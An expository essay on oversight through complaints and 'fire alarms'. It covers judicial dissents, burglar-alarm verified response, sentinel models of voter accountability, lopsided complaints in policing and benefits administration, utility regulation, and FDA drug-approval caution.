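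Beim and colleagues suggest that judges might solve this by building a reputation for dissenting only in egregious cases. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, warned in 1990 of the "danger of crying wolf too often". However, Larsen and Devins (2026) raise the possibility that some judges write separate opinions to show their commitment to a "partisan team". If so, a higher court would learn little from the fact that a judge had dissented.

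A complaint is more convincing when it comes from someone who would normally have agreed with the decision. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec tested part of the theory in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2016), using cases from 1986 to 2002 in which all the active judges of an appeals court could vote to rehear a panel's decision. Such courts rehear only about 1% of cases. A dissent from a judge whose views were far from the majority's had a 3% chance of leading to a rehearing, compared with 17% when the dissenter's views were very close to the majority's.

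The initial likelihood of a violation also matters. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the panel's views were far from those of the full court, and by about 3 points when they were close. This fits Bayes' rule, under which the same complaint is more believable when the delegate had more reason to drift. The evidence is not conclusive, because judges who break with natural allies may do so in cases that are more important or where the decision is more clearly wrong. The results also do not show that panels comply less when dissents become too common, the model's most surprising prediction.

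### Burglar alarms and verified response

Burglar alarms are a literal case of the same problem. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) reports that 94% to 99% of the activations that police respond to in the United States are false. Some happen because owners enter the wrong code or sensors malfunction. In one British study, insects set off 30% of the alarms and pets another 10%.

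The burglar alarms may still be accurate in the sense that they rarely go off by mistake. One that misfires one night a year does so on fewer than 0.3% of nights. But burglaries are so rare that nearly every activation is false.

Police departments came to give these alarm calls low priority, much as Congress should do with complaints from sentinels that often raise false alarms. In Salt Lake City, officers took 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm. In 2000 they responded to 9,439 alarms, of which 64 were valid. At the department's estimate of $60 a response, each valid alarm cost about $8,800 to find. Many cities had tried fining or educating the owners of troublesome alarms, but more than 90% of activations were still false.

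In December 2000 Salt Lake City adopted a policy called verified response. Police no longer go to a burglar alarm until someone has checked the premises and found signs of an actual or attempted break-in. A private guard usually makes the check, for about $35. If the guard finds such signs, the police treat the call as urgent.

The policy adds verification and makes the alarm's owner pay for it. Verification doesn't always need a person. By 2012, British police chiefs had decided that officers would respond only to confirmed alarms, and a second activation indicating movement inside the building can count as confirmation. The same logic applies to two groups of sentinels whose mistakes are unrelated.

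Salt Lake City's police responded to only 898 alarms in 2001 and 350 in 2016. Most of the responses in 2001 were to false panic, robbery and duress alarms. The average time from dispatch to arrival for the most urgent calls of all kinds fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002, even though the city had fewer patrol officers. Road improvements may have helped, but freeing officers from thousands of useless trips probably did too.

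The effect on burglary is less clear. The city recorded 2,169 burglaries in 2000 and 2,512 in 2002, and the number then fell unevenly to 1,727 in 2016. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted combination of similar cities that had not adopted the policy, and found that verified response was associated with 26% fewer burglaries a year. They suggest that burglars took time to learn that police were arriving faster. That is plausible, but because they had detailed data from only one city that adopted the policy, they "do not claim causation".

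False alarms reported to the police fell by 97% over two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado. Broomfield rarely imposed fines and let officers who weren't busy respond to alarms, so owners had less reason to arrange their own checks.

Critics fear that the policy will encourage burglars, who know that the police will not come at once. Private guards typically arrive within 6 to 15 minutes, which is faster than the police where they used to take 40 minutes, but could be slower in a town where the police came quickly. An owner who is away and has nobody to send must pay for a guard or risk no response to a real burglary.

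Another risk is that fewer people will install alarms. Blackstone and colleagues found that new alarm permits in Salt Lake City fell by 62% from the five years before the change to the five years after. The American studies they cite found that homes without alarms were 2.7 times as likely to be burgled, though some British research has questioned whether alarms still prevent burglaries. If alarms do deter burglars, a policy that makes each call to the police more believable could also leave more homes without that protection.

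## How a sentinel's motives change what the principal learns

Voters are principals too. They hand decisions to politicians, rarely watch them, and can replace them at the next election. Much of what they hear about an incumbent's mistakes comes from people with a motive, such as a rival who wants the job or a group that wants a particular policy.

In 1993 the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued that activists who monitor legislators let even inattentive citizens control their representatives. *Oversight, Accountability, and Constituency Ignorance* (Clinton and Tessin, 2008) lists his four conditions. Legislators must want re-election. Citizens must care about outcomes such as clean water and be able to form views on the policies that affect them. Citizens must also be able to judge a legislator's voting record. Finally, some activists must have reasons to monitor legislators and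 report their failures. Arnold thought that challengers had perhaps the strongest reasons, since nearly all of them search an incumbent's record for material to attack. Groups hurt by a policy would also publicise who was to blame. Legislators can't predict which vote a rival will use against them, so it is safest to consider how voters would react to each one.

Cameron and Gordon (2021) use a model in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* to show that sentinels can help voters pick better politicians, but can also lead less able politicians to choose policies they believe are wrong.

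### A mayor, some valves and a sentinel

In the model, an incumbent chooses between two policies, one of which is right. Suppose a mayor must decide whether to replace the old valves in a city's water system. The valves are equally likely to be worn out or sound, and voters want new ones only if the old ones are worn out. Without a sentinel, voters learn neither what the mayor decided nor whether it was right.

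A high-skilled mayor always knows the condition of the valves. A low-skilled mayor has information that is correct with probability *q*, between one half and 1. Both want re-election, and their chances rise as voters become more confident that the mayor is high-skilled. Voters do best if every mayor acts on their information, because even a low-skilled mayor's information is right more often than wrong.

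The sentinel sometimes obtains evidence of whether the mayor's decision was right, with probability π1 if the mayor replaced the valves and π0 if the mayor left them alone. These probabilities can differ because a needless replacement leaves a large bill and a pile of sound valves, whereas worn valves may leak for years before anybody notices.

Cameron and Gordon consider three kinds of sentinel:

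- A *neutral sentinel* wants what the voters want, a high-skilled mayor, and passes on whatever it learns.
- A *challenger* wants the mayor's job and gains from anything that makes the mayor look bad.
- An *interested party* always wants the same policy and doesn't care who is mayor. A taxpayers' group that opposes all new spending would be an example.

### Claims that voters cannot check

*Cheap talk* is a report that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Voters can believe cheap talk from a sentinel they know to be neutral. They should ignore it from a challenger, who would accuse the mayor of a blunder whether or not the mayor had made one. They should also ignore it from the taxpayers' group, which would call new valves a waste whatever state the old ones were in.

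This result is harsher than Lupia and McCubbins's. The model has no penalty for lying and no third party to expose a lie, so voters have reason to believe a sentinel only if it shares their interests. But biased cheap talk also does no harm in this model, because a mayor who knows that voters will disregard the sentinel has no reason to change course.

### How scrutiny can make decisions worse

*Hard evidence* is a report that voters can check with almost no effort, so a sentinel can withhold it but not fake it. A challenger with hard evidence publishes the mayor's mistakes and keeps quiet about the successes. High-skilled mayors make no mistakes in the model, so one piece of bad news proves that the mayor is low-skilled. A low-skilled mayor therefore tries to make bad news as unlikely as possible.

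Suppose a low-skilled mayor's information indicates that the valves are worn out. Replacing them is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, and the challenger can then prove it with probability π1, so the risk of bad news is (1 − *q*)π1. Leaving them alone is a mistake with probability *q*, and the risk of bad news is *q*π0. The mayor does better to leave the valves alone if the first risk is greater than the second, which happens when

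π1/π0 > *q*/(1 − *q*).

The left side measures how much easier it is to get evidence about a replacement than about a decision to do nothing. The right side is the odds that the mayor's information is correct. Even a small difference in exposure can lead a mayor with poor information to act against that information.

Take *q* = 0.6 and π1 = 0.5:

| | π0 = 0.2 | π0 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bad news if the mayor replaces the valves | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
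| Risk of bad news if the mayor leaves them alone | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| π1/π0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| *q*/(1 − *q*) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What the mayor does | Leaves them alone, against the information | Replaces them |

In the first case, the low-skilled mayor never replaces the valves, because leaving them alone is safer whatever the information suggests. That policy is right half the time, whereas following the information would be right 60% of the time. Either less scrutiny of replacements or more scrutiny of neglect would fix this. Once π0 rises above a third, the mayor no longer has a safe option and might as well follow the information.

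Voters also benefit, because bad news helps them identify low-skilled mayors and vote them out. Cameron and Gordon therefore conclude that a challenger could help or hurt voters overall.

### Lenient judges and harsh ones

In criminal sentencing, one kind of mistake seems to be easier to expose than the other. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon, 2004) reports that trial judges in 39 American states face re-election. It argues that voters know so little about judges' work that a single publicised case can be decisive, and that they are more likely to notice a sentence that is too light than one that is too heavy. If a judge releases somebody who then commits a robbery, the victim may complain, but imprisoning somebody for five years longer than necessary produces no comparable event to report.

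In Kansas, 14 judicial districts choose judges in partisan elections, while in 17 others voters decide only whether to keep the sitting judge, who runs unopposed. Gordon and Huber (2007), in *The Effect of Electoral Competitiveness on Incumbent Behavior*, found that judges in the partisan districts sentenced more severely. This fits the model but doesn't prove that the judges went against their own view of what was right for voters. They may have imposed harsher sentences because that was what voters wanted.

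Cameron and Gordon use the same idea to help explain why American criminal justice became more punitive between 1990 and 2010, even as crime fell. The number of people in prison, on probation or on parole rose from about 8 per 1,000 residents in 1980 to nearly 25 in 2007. During those years, there was plenty of news about crime victims but little about the harm done by long sentences. Phone cameras later made police violence much easier to document, so politicians also had to fear bad headlines about harshness. Cameron and Gordon think this helped make reform politically safer, though they acknowledge other causes and offer the history as an illustration rather than a test.

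### When the sentinel and the delegate want the same silence

An interested party with hard evidence distorts the mayor's choice more than a challenger does. The taxpayers' group publishes evidence that replacing the valves was wrong or that leaving them alone was right, and suppresses everything else. A challenger caused no distortion when the mayor was low-skilled and π0 was 0.4. With the taxpayers' group, the same mayor faces a 20% risk of bad news and no chance of good news from replacing the valves, but no risk of bad news and a 16% chance of good news from leaving them alone. The mayor will therefore leave them alone, and would do so at any values of *q*, π1 and π0 that the model allows.

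In the outcome Cameron and Gordon describe, the evidence that still gets out doesn't help voters choose a mayor, although they count it as some benefit to voters. The low-skilled mayor always leaves the valves alone, so the group can publish good news whenever the valves were sound and it has proof. A high-skilled mayor would also have left sound valves alone, so the same news is just as likely under either mayor. Voters therefore learn nothing from it about the mayor's skill, and they get worse decisions as well.

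So far the mayor has had no way to reply. But politicians usually advertise their successes, so Cameron and Gordon next suppose that the mayor has the same hard evidence as the sentinel and can publish it. If the sentinel is a challenger, the mayor publishes all the good news and the challenger publishes all the bad, so voters see everything a neutral sentinel would have shown them. Cameron and Gordon compare this to an idealised trial, in which the prosecution presents everything incriminating and the defence presents everything that helps the accused. They take the comparison from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999).

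The interested party is harder to offset because its interests sometimes align with the mayor's. If the mayor leaves worn valves alone, the taxpayers' group hides the evidence to protect its favourite policy, and the mayor hides it to protect a reputation. Cameron and Gordon call this implicit collusion. The two sides don't need to make a deal or even speak to each other.

The mayor's chance to claim credit makes resistance more attractive. With π0 = 0.4, resisting the group by replacing the valves now brings a 30% chance of good news and a 20% chance of bad news, while leaving them alone still brings a 16% chance of good news and no bad news. The mayor benefits from resisting only if good news would help their re-election chances over 1.4 times as much as bad news would hurt them. A low-skilled mayor whom voters already trust is especially likely to give in, because good news adds little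 to a high reputation and bad news destroys it.

Another interested party with the opposite aim could break up the collusion. For example, a company that makes valves would have reason to publish proof that the old ones were worn out. Cameron and Gordon expect a place with many groups to resemble the neutral case, and a place with one dominant industry to be most at risk.

The table sets out their results. "Distortion" means that a low-skilled incumbent sometimes chooses the policy more likely to be wrong.

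| Sentinel | Cheap talk | Hard evidence | Hard evidence, and the incumbent can publish good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | All evidence gets out, no distortion | All evidence gets out, no distortion | All evidence gets out, no distortion |
| Challenger | Nothing gets out, no distortion | Only bad news gets out, distortion in some cases | All evidence gets out, no distortion |
| Interested party | Nothing gets out, no distortion | Some evidence gets out, distortion always | Some evidence gets out, distortion in some cases |

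The results for the neutral sentinel are a little too optimistic. Suppose again that π0 = 0.2, and that voters initially see a 50% chance that the mayor is high-skilled. If they expect every mayor to follow the available information, good news raises that figure to 62.5%, bad news cuts it to zero, and no news leaves it unchanged. A low-skilled mayor who replaces the valves has an average reputation of 43.75%, compared with 45% for one who leaves them alone. If the chance of re-election rises in proportion to reputation, the low-skilled mayor still goes against the information and leaves the valves alone.

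Evidence tends to expose a low-skilled mayor, even when a neutral sentinel publishes all of it, so such a mayor prefers the policy that produces less evidence. Neutrality does reduce the problem, since with these numbers the mayor deviates only if π1/π0 exceeds 2, compared with 1.5 when the sentinel is a challenger. The same reduction occurs when a challenger and a mayor together publish all the evidence.

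In the published version of the chapter, Cameron and Gordon (2023) call fire alarms a "distant second-best" to a fully informed electorate. That seems right for elections, although electorates are rarely, if ever, fully informed.

### What silence means

When a known critic has nothing bad to report, voters should think better of the incumbent. Suppose that π1 = 0.5 and π0 = 0.4, so that the low-skilled mayor follows the information, and that voters again start with a 50% estimate that the mayor is high-skilled. The challenger will have bad news about a low-skilled mayor 18% of the time and never about a high-skilled one. By Bayes' rule, silence from the challenger raises the voters' estimate to 55%.

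Silence from an interested party can also be good news. Cameron and Gordon's example is a civil engineers' association that always favours more spending on roads and bridges. The association would publish any proof that the bridges were crumbling, so its silence suggests that they are in decent shape. The same reasoning leads a sensible buyer to suspect that a seller who doesn't mention a product's quality has something to hide. Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008).

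But a sentinel's silence is reassuring only if the sentinel would have spoken up if something were wrong. Clinton and Tessin tested this part of Arnold's account with a survey of 13,111 people before the congressional elections of November 2000. They asked about two prominent House of Representatives votes, the 1998 vote to impeach President Clinton and the May 2000 vote to normalise trade with China. Members' votes are public, so the evidence was easy to verify.

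Clinton and Tessin estimate that a majority of constituents disagreed with their representative's vote in 58% of districts on trade and 32% on impeachment, so many challengers had a vote they could criticize. Yet only about 9% of respondents correctly said how their representative had voted on trade, and 25% on impeachment. If sentinels were raising alarms, people should have known more where disagreement was greater. Where disagreement was 10 percentage points higher, knowledge was about 1 point higher on trade and about 1 point lower on impeachment, and only the trade difference was statistically significant.

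Challengers and interest groups had barely tried to inform voters, at least on television. In the 75 largest media markets, 66 campaign broadcasts (0.03% of the total) mentioned impeachment. Clinton and Tessin found only one race in which an advertisement was really about either vote, and in that race the incumbent was answering a challenger's attacks. Experienced challengers were no more likely to run against members who had defied their districts on trade, even in states where candidates could still enter the race after the vote.

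Clinton and Tessin studied only two votes, and challengers may have used leaflets instead or decided that other issues would win more support. But if challengers didn't think these votes were worth advertising, they are even less likely to advertise an obscure vote on water policy. If the challenger in the valve example publicised only half of the provable mistakes, silence would be less informative and would raise the mayor's reputation to 52% instead of 55%.

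A safe incumbent may not face a serious challenger. *Challenger Entry and Electoral Accountability* points out that most models of elections with active challengers assume that one always runs. In practice, running takes money and effort, and Gordon, Huber and Landa (2006), in *Challenger Entry and Voter Learning*, show that a challenger's decision to run despite these demands can itself be informative. Even before the campaign begins, voters may learn something from a serious rival's judgment that the incumbent is worth challenging.

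### Voters who misread the sentinel

Cameron and Gordon's results depend on several simplifying assumptions. The two policies are equally likely to be right, so incumbents have no popular choice to pander to. Politicians differ only in skill, although many real voters care at least as much about a candidate's values. Voters in the model also update their beliefs rationally, understand the sentinel's motives and can check the evidence.

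People may not update rationally, especially in response to silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could reveal private information to another or withhold it. Players tended to reveal favourable information and withhold unfavourable information, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Voters who make the same mistake will think too well of a mayor who publishes no successes. If they also underestimate what a critic's silence means, they will give too little credit to a mayor whose challenger can find nothing wrong.

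Even a perfectly rational audience will struggle to interpret silence when it doesn't know the sentinel's motives. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2021) models a seller whose profit on a product is unknown to the buyer. If the seller stays silent, the buyer can't tell whether the seller is hiding a flaw in a product it wants to sell or a virtue in one it would rather not sell.

Onuchic found that disclosing motives can backfire. A seller values information partly because it helps the seller steer buyers towards more profitable products. Once buyers know which products are more profitable, the seller can no longer steer them this way and may put less effort into finding out which products are good. Forcing lobby groups to reveal their funders could likewise make their reports easier to interpret but give the groups less reason to investigate.

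Checkable evidence matters most. If voters can't check a challenger's proof, it is no more credible than an unsupported claim, and the incumbent can dismiss it as fake. Cameron and Gordon therefore emphasize trusted news outlets and fact-checkers. But these are sentinels too, and voters may doubt their motives.

Steimer (2026), in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*, describes a model of this problem by Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo. Citizens hear an overseer criticise an incumbent, but the overseer may be responsible or may be malicious and just want to hurt the incumbent. They have to judge the accusation and the accuser at the same time. A responsible overseer tries to protect its credibility by criticising only when the evidence is strong. A malicious one doesn't hold back in this way, so as responsible overseers become more cautious,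 any given criticism is more likely to be malicious. Gulotty and Luo call this the "fake news effect".

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of an incumbent's actions are abuses of power, and that citizens think there is a 20% chance that the overseer is malicious and criticises everything. If a responsible overseer would criticise every abuse and, by mistake, 10% of innocent actions, a criticism has a 47% chance of being right. Now suppose that a responsible overseer would instead criticise only the clearest half of the abuses and never make a mistake. Because citizens can't tell which kind of overseer they have, a criticism would have a 71% chance of coming from a malicious one, and its chance of being right would fall from 47% to 43%.

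## What one-sided complaints do to a delegate's decisions

The low-skilled mayor left worn-out valves alone because that mistake was harder to expose than a needless replacement. Agencies that depend on complaints face a similar problem. An applicant who is wrongly refused a visa will probably complain, but one who is wrongly granted a visa will not. If superiors investigate only when somebody complains, wrongly granting a visa is the safer mistake for the official, even when it does more harm. The official can face this incentive even if every complaint is honest and the official is competent.

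### Rare disasters and everyday accidents

Hopenhayn and Lohmann's *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (1996) traced this kind of distortion to how principals respond to outside information. The principal knows less about a risk than the agency that regulates it, and relies on alarms from the media, interest groups and constituents. But some of the agency's mistakes produce more outside information than others, and the principal can react only to the information it receives, so its rule for intervening becomes lopsided too.

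An agency that knows the rule will lean towards decisions unlikely to trigger it, which biases regulation. Regulation also becomes inconsistent, because two equally dangerous activities may produce different signals and so be treated differently. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argued that these problems arise when the principal's tools are simple and its information is coarse compared with the complexity of what the agency regulates. They predicted that agencies would regulate low-probability hazards too strictly and high-probability hazards too loosely.

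For example, suppose an agency inspects chemical plants and building sites. Each year, the legislature hears only whether a plant has exploded and whether any worker has died in a fall. Beforehand, it thinks that for each hazard there is a 20% chance the agency has been slack.

| | Plant explosion | Fatal fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a given year if the agency is diligent | 1% | 90% |
| Chance in a given year if the agency is slack | 10% | 99% |
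| Chance that the agency was slack, given the accident | 71% | 22% |

Slackness adds 9 percentage points to the risk in both cases, but an explosion is strong evidence of slackness and a fatal fall is hardly any. A legislature short of time would investigate explosions and ignore falls. The agency would have a reason to move inspectors from building sites to chemical plants, even if they would save more lives at building sites. If the legislature learned how many workers had died, rather than just whether any had, it could tell a bad year from a normal one.

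The usual explanation for this pattern is that people overestimate rare dangers and underestimate common ones, and agencies respond to the public's fears. In the example, the pattern appears even though nobody misjudges a probability. Both explanations could be true, and strict rules about rare disasters fit either one, but the remedies differ. Better statistics on falls would help the legislature in the example, but they might not calm a public that overreacts to explosions.

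### Officials who avoid complaints by saying yes

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) studied officials who approve or refuse things that clients want whether or not they should have them, such as welfare benefits or unnecessary medical procedures.

In the model, each client knows whether they are entitled to the benefit. The official has to work this out and is right with probability *q*, which is more than one half. Clients complain if the official wrongly refuses them, but not if the refusal is correct, because complaining takes a little effort and an investigation would only confirm the decision. Nobody complains about a grant. If an investigation finds a mistake, the official receives a penalty.

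Suppose the official concludes that a client is not entitled. A refusal will be wrong with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the client complains and superiors investigate with probability *c*. A grant will be wrong with probability *q*, but superiors will find out only if they investigate a grant that nobody has contested, which they do with probability *g*. The official is willing to refuse only if

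(1 − *q*)*c* ≤ *qg*.

Superiors want a high *c*, because every complaint in this model is justified, and a low *g*, because most grants are correct. But that combination encourages officials to grant benefits to people who should not have them.

The table covers 100 clients, half of whom are entitled, and officials who are right 60% of the time. It follows a case Prendergast works through, in which each further investigation is more expensive than the last. The first column shows the best policy if superiors could count on officials to be honest, and the second shows the best policy that makes honesty worthwhile for officials.

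| | If officials were honest anyway | Given officials' incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints investigated | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Uncontested grants investigated | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Risk of a penalty for an honest refusal | 40% | 32% |
| Risk of a penalty for granting against the evidence | 24% | 32% |
| Mistakes corrected | 28 of 40 | 26 of 40 |

Superiors ignore some complaints that they know are right and inspect more grants that nobody has complained about. They carry out 42 investigations instead of 40 and correct fewer mistakes. Congress had reason to ignore complaints from the noisier sentinels because so many were false, but here superiors ignore some even though none are false.

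The model also predicts that superiors will ignore more complaints about less competent officials, who have more to fear from a refusal, and will delay decisions so that officials can be surer of them. On average, their oversight will lean against clients, because they will reverse too few refusals and too many grants. The earlier paper, *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, adds that agencies tend to hire officials biased against clients.

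Ordinary businesses mostly avoid this problem. If a customer doesn't complain to Amazon, the parcel has probably arrived, which is what both wanted. Prendergast argues that governments use officials precisely where they can't trust people to choose for themselves. Few suspects would choose to be arrested, for example, and few complain when the police let them go.

The model would explain several things people dislike about bureaucracies, including slow decisions and a habit of ignoring complaints. But an underfunded agency would have the same faults, so they are weak evidence for the model. The model also requires superiors to commit to ignoring complaints they know are justified, which would be hard to defend to a judge or a journalist.

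### Drive and wave in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) offers a better test because it changed its complaints procedure twice. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) describes both changes. In 1998, after a scandal over crimes committed by an anti-gang squad, the department began to investigate every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, and the department upheld about half of them. The average investigation took almost nine months in 1999, and officers could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint was open. In November 2002, facing a huge backlog, the department let commanding officers dismiss complaints they considered frivolous.

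An officer who makes no arrests gives suspects little to complain about. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Control of LAPD Is Elusive Despite Reforms* reports that an assistant chief told an inquiry in 1991 that the officers who drew the most complaints also made many arrests. After 1998, many officers seem to have concluded that they could avoid complaints by making fewer arrests. They stayed in their cars and drove past trouble, which they called "drive and wave". In a 2003 survey, more than 90% of officers agreed that the threat of complaints kept the police from being proactive on the street.

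Arrests per crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002, and returned to their 1998 level by 2006. For the more serious crimes, the rate fell by 29% and then recovered about half of the loss. The overall rate for the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby areas and did not change its procedure, varied by no more than 4%. Prendergast also compared the two forces station by station, using serious crimes other than aggravated assault, and found smaller declines for 1999 to 2002, between 12% and 26% depending on the method.

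The scandal itself might have reduced arrests by damaging relations between the police and the public, but that would not easily explain the recovery. Arrests rose almost at once after the department relaxed its procedure, which it did because of a backlog and without publicising the change.

Fewer arrests are not necessarily bad. In Prendergast's model of the reforms, suspects complain about excessive force and victims complain about officers who don't try to solve crimes. Complaints from suspects discourage force, but they also make officers reluctant to get involved, because an encounter can escalate even when the officer means to behave well. If victims have little influence, avoiding encounters becomes the safest choice. After the department relaxed the procedure, recorded use of force per serious crime rose by about 35%. The stricter system may therefore have prevented some violence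 as well as some useful police work.

Victims seem to have had little influence. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only 9 of them concerned a failure to investigate properly. Only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest, so a victim can't easily tell whether an officer tried. Drug offences usually have no victim to complain, so if victims' complaints had kept officers working, drug arrests should have fallen much further than arrests for other crimes. But drug arrests fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002, compared with 34% for other crimes.

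The withdrawal may have contributed to deaths. Between 1998 and 2002, homicides rose by 49% in the LAPD's area and did not change in the sheriff's. Homicides in the LAPD's area then fell by 35% by 2006. But before 1998, homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's area than in the sheriff's, so the two were not perfectly comparable. Prendergast believes the changes in oversight affected homicides but draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

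### Keeping the electricity company quiet

An official may give in to avoid embarrassment, even when no superior threatens a penalty. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models a regulator who wants to make good decisions but also wants a good reputation with peers and future employers. The regulator should cut a company's prices if its costs are low and otherwise leave them alone. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only imperfect evidence of them. The company announces beforehand that it will complain, or "squawk", about a mistaken price cut but stay silent if the regulator leaves prices alone.

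Suppose the evidence is right 90% of the time for an able regulator and 60% of the time for a less able one, and outsiders start with a 50% estimate that the regulator is able. If all regulators follow the evidence, a justified price cut raises that estimate to 60% and a mistaken one lowers it to 20%. Leaving prices alone keeps it at 50%, because outsiders never learn whether that was right. When the evidence favours a cut, an able regulator who makes one can expect the estimate to average 56%, but a less able regulator can expect only 44%.

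Less able regulators will therefore sometimes leave prices alone when they should cut them, if they care enough about their reputations. They won't always do so, because if they did, only able regulators would cut prices, and any cut would improve a regulator's reputation. Unlike the bureaucrats in older theories of *regulatory capture*, these regulators take no bribes or favours.

Leaver tested the two theories on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. When a company's costs fall, its commission can open a formal review to lower the company's prices. The review makes cost data public, so outsiders can see whether the review was justified, but they learn little if the commission does nothing.

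The test uses the length of commissioners' terms. Leaver's theory predicts that longer terms will lead to more reviews when costs are falling, because commissioners with short terms will soon need their reputations elsewhere. The capture theory predicts fewer reviews, because a company has more time to build a corrupt relationship with commissioners who stay longer.

The results favoured Leaver's theory. Longer terms never made a review less likely. When operating expenses were at their lowest, a review was 12 percentage points more likely under a six-year term than under a five-year term. When expenses were at their highest, there was no difference. An additional year in the term was also associated with residential prices that were lower by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour.

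Leaver estimates the saving at roughly $20 a year per household. This is probably too high, because it is based on the average household having used 105 million BTU of electricity, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. A household using a more typical 10,000 kilowatt-hours would save about $7.

The evidence is only suggestive. States choose the length of their commissioners' terms, and those that choose longer ones may differ in other ways, though Leaver used several statistical methods to allow for this. In some of the simpler models, which were based on changes within each company over time, the effect was not significantly larger when costs were falling. Still, the findings suggest that short terms, which some reformers want in order to prevent corruption, could make regulators more anxious to avoid criticism.

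### Drugs approved too early or too late

In drug approval, a mistake that draws no complaints can still kill people. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a dangerous drug, doctors may trace deaths to it, and the relatives will know whom to blame. But if the FDA delays a good drug, some patients will die whom it would have saved, and their relatives may never find out.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives too much weight to deaths from drugs it has approved. Suppose a drug would save 15 of every 100 patients who took it and kill 10. A regulator who counted all deaths equally would approve it, but one who gave deaths caused by the drug more than one and a half times the weight of deaths it prevented would reject it. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour counting them equally. They attribute the FDA's caution partly to its wish to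 avoid blame, and partly to a widespread feeling that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Both would make the agency cautious, so, as with rare disasters, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

There is some evidence that the FDA is too cautious. It approved the cancer drug Eloxatin in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had done so. Robin Forrest and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of FDA decisions and found that the agency usually followed its expert advisers, and that when it departed from their advice, it was usually more cautious than they were (reported in Craven 2026, *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*).

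The FDA approved drugs much faster once other people drew attention to delays. Complaints that Americans were waiting longer than Europeans for new drugs helped bring about a 1992 law that set targets for review times and charged companies fees to pay for more reviewing. The median time to approval fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003 for standard drugs, and from 14 months to about 6 for priority drugs. The share of new drugs on the US market that were approved there first rose from 28% before the law to 50% after a further law in 1997.

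Patients and their families have also drawn attention to delay. The family of Abigail Burroughs, who had head and neck cancer, tried to get her an experimental drug called Erbitux. A group named after her later argued in court that patients had a constitutional right to such drugs. It lost in 2007, but the family's campaign publicized the issue. The studies that Forrest and colleagues reviewed linked faster approvals to media attention, the prominence of the disease and the wealth of patient groups. If those links are causal, the FDA is less cautious when someone can complain effectively about delay.

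Two thirds of the studies used speed to measure the quality of decisions, but a quick decision may either correct an old bias or introduce a new mistake. The 1992 law also led the FDA to make many decisions close to its deadlines, which raised questions about their quality.

A count of bad drugs isn't enough to show whether the FDA is too strict or too lenient. Companies withdrew 16 of the 548 new drugs it approved between 1975 and 1999, and 45 received the most serious kind of warning label after approval. We would also need to know how many people died waiting for drugs that worked, and there is no comparable list of those deaths.

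### Correcting the imbalance

Discounting complaints from the noisy side is easy, but it can leave people with no remedy for real abuses. The LAPD received 800 complaints of racial profiling between 2007 and 2009 and upheld none of them. Many may have been unfounded, but an officer who did profile people had little reason to worry about a complaint.

A department could instead penalize officers more heavily for complaints from victims than for complaints from suspects. Prendergast points out that dismissal is about the harshest penalty a department can impose, so it may have to create this difference by reducing the penalties for suspects' complaints. That would make officers more willing to get involved, but also more willing to use force.

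Paying officers for arrests would have a similar drawback and might encourage false arrests. It would also be hard to do fairly, because a street officer in Los Angeles arrested an average of only five or six people a year for serious crimes.

Prendergast's more promising suggestion is to check unsolved cases at random to see whether the officer followed them up properly. This is a patrol aimed at mistakes that are unlikely to set off an alarm. Checking decisions that nobody complains about can still take a lot of work. In the benefits example, superiors had to inspect about half of all uncontested grants to keep officials honest. Drug regulators have an easier starting point, because they can look first at drugs that other countries have approved but they have not.

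By inspecting both kinds of decision, the principal could also compare error rates. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes a similar test for organisations that make decisions with algorithms. An organisation that expects many complaints about refusals may skew its algorithm towards wrongful grants. The paper treats lopsided errors as grounds for suspicion unless they have a good reason, such as one kind of mistake being more harmful or harder to avoid.

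Another remedy is to encourage complaints from the side that rarely makes them. The LAPD could make it easier for victims to start an investigation into neglected cases, but many victims would still not know whether the officer had tried. Body cameras can even increase the imbalance, because they make suspects' complaints more credible but do little to show a victim what an officer failed to do. Prendergast therefore argues that whenever suspects gain influence, victims should gain some too.

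Leaver's results suggest that regulators should have longer terms, although this also makes it harder to remove bad ones. She expects regulators to give in to companies less often when more informed groups are watching, but consumers and environmental groups may struggle to organise.

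## Who is placed to complain, and which harms no one reports

People can object to an agency's decision only if they hear about it in time, have a right to be heard and can afford to use that right. Legislators settle much of this when they write the agency's procedures. In 1987 Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that politicians write "much of administrative law" to keep control of policy, according to another set of student notes, Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*.

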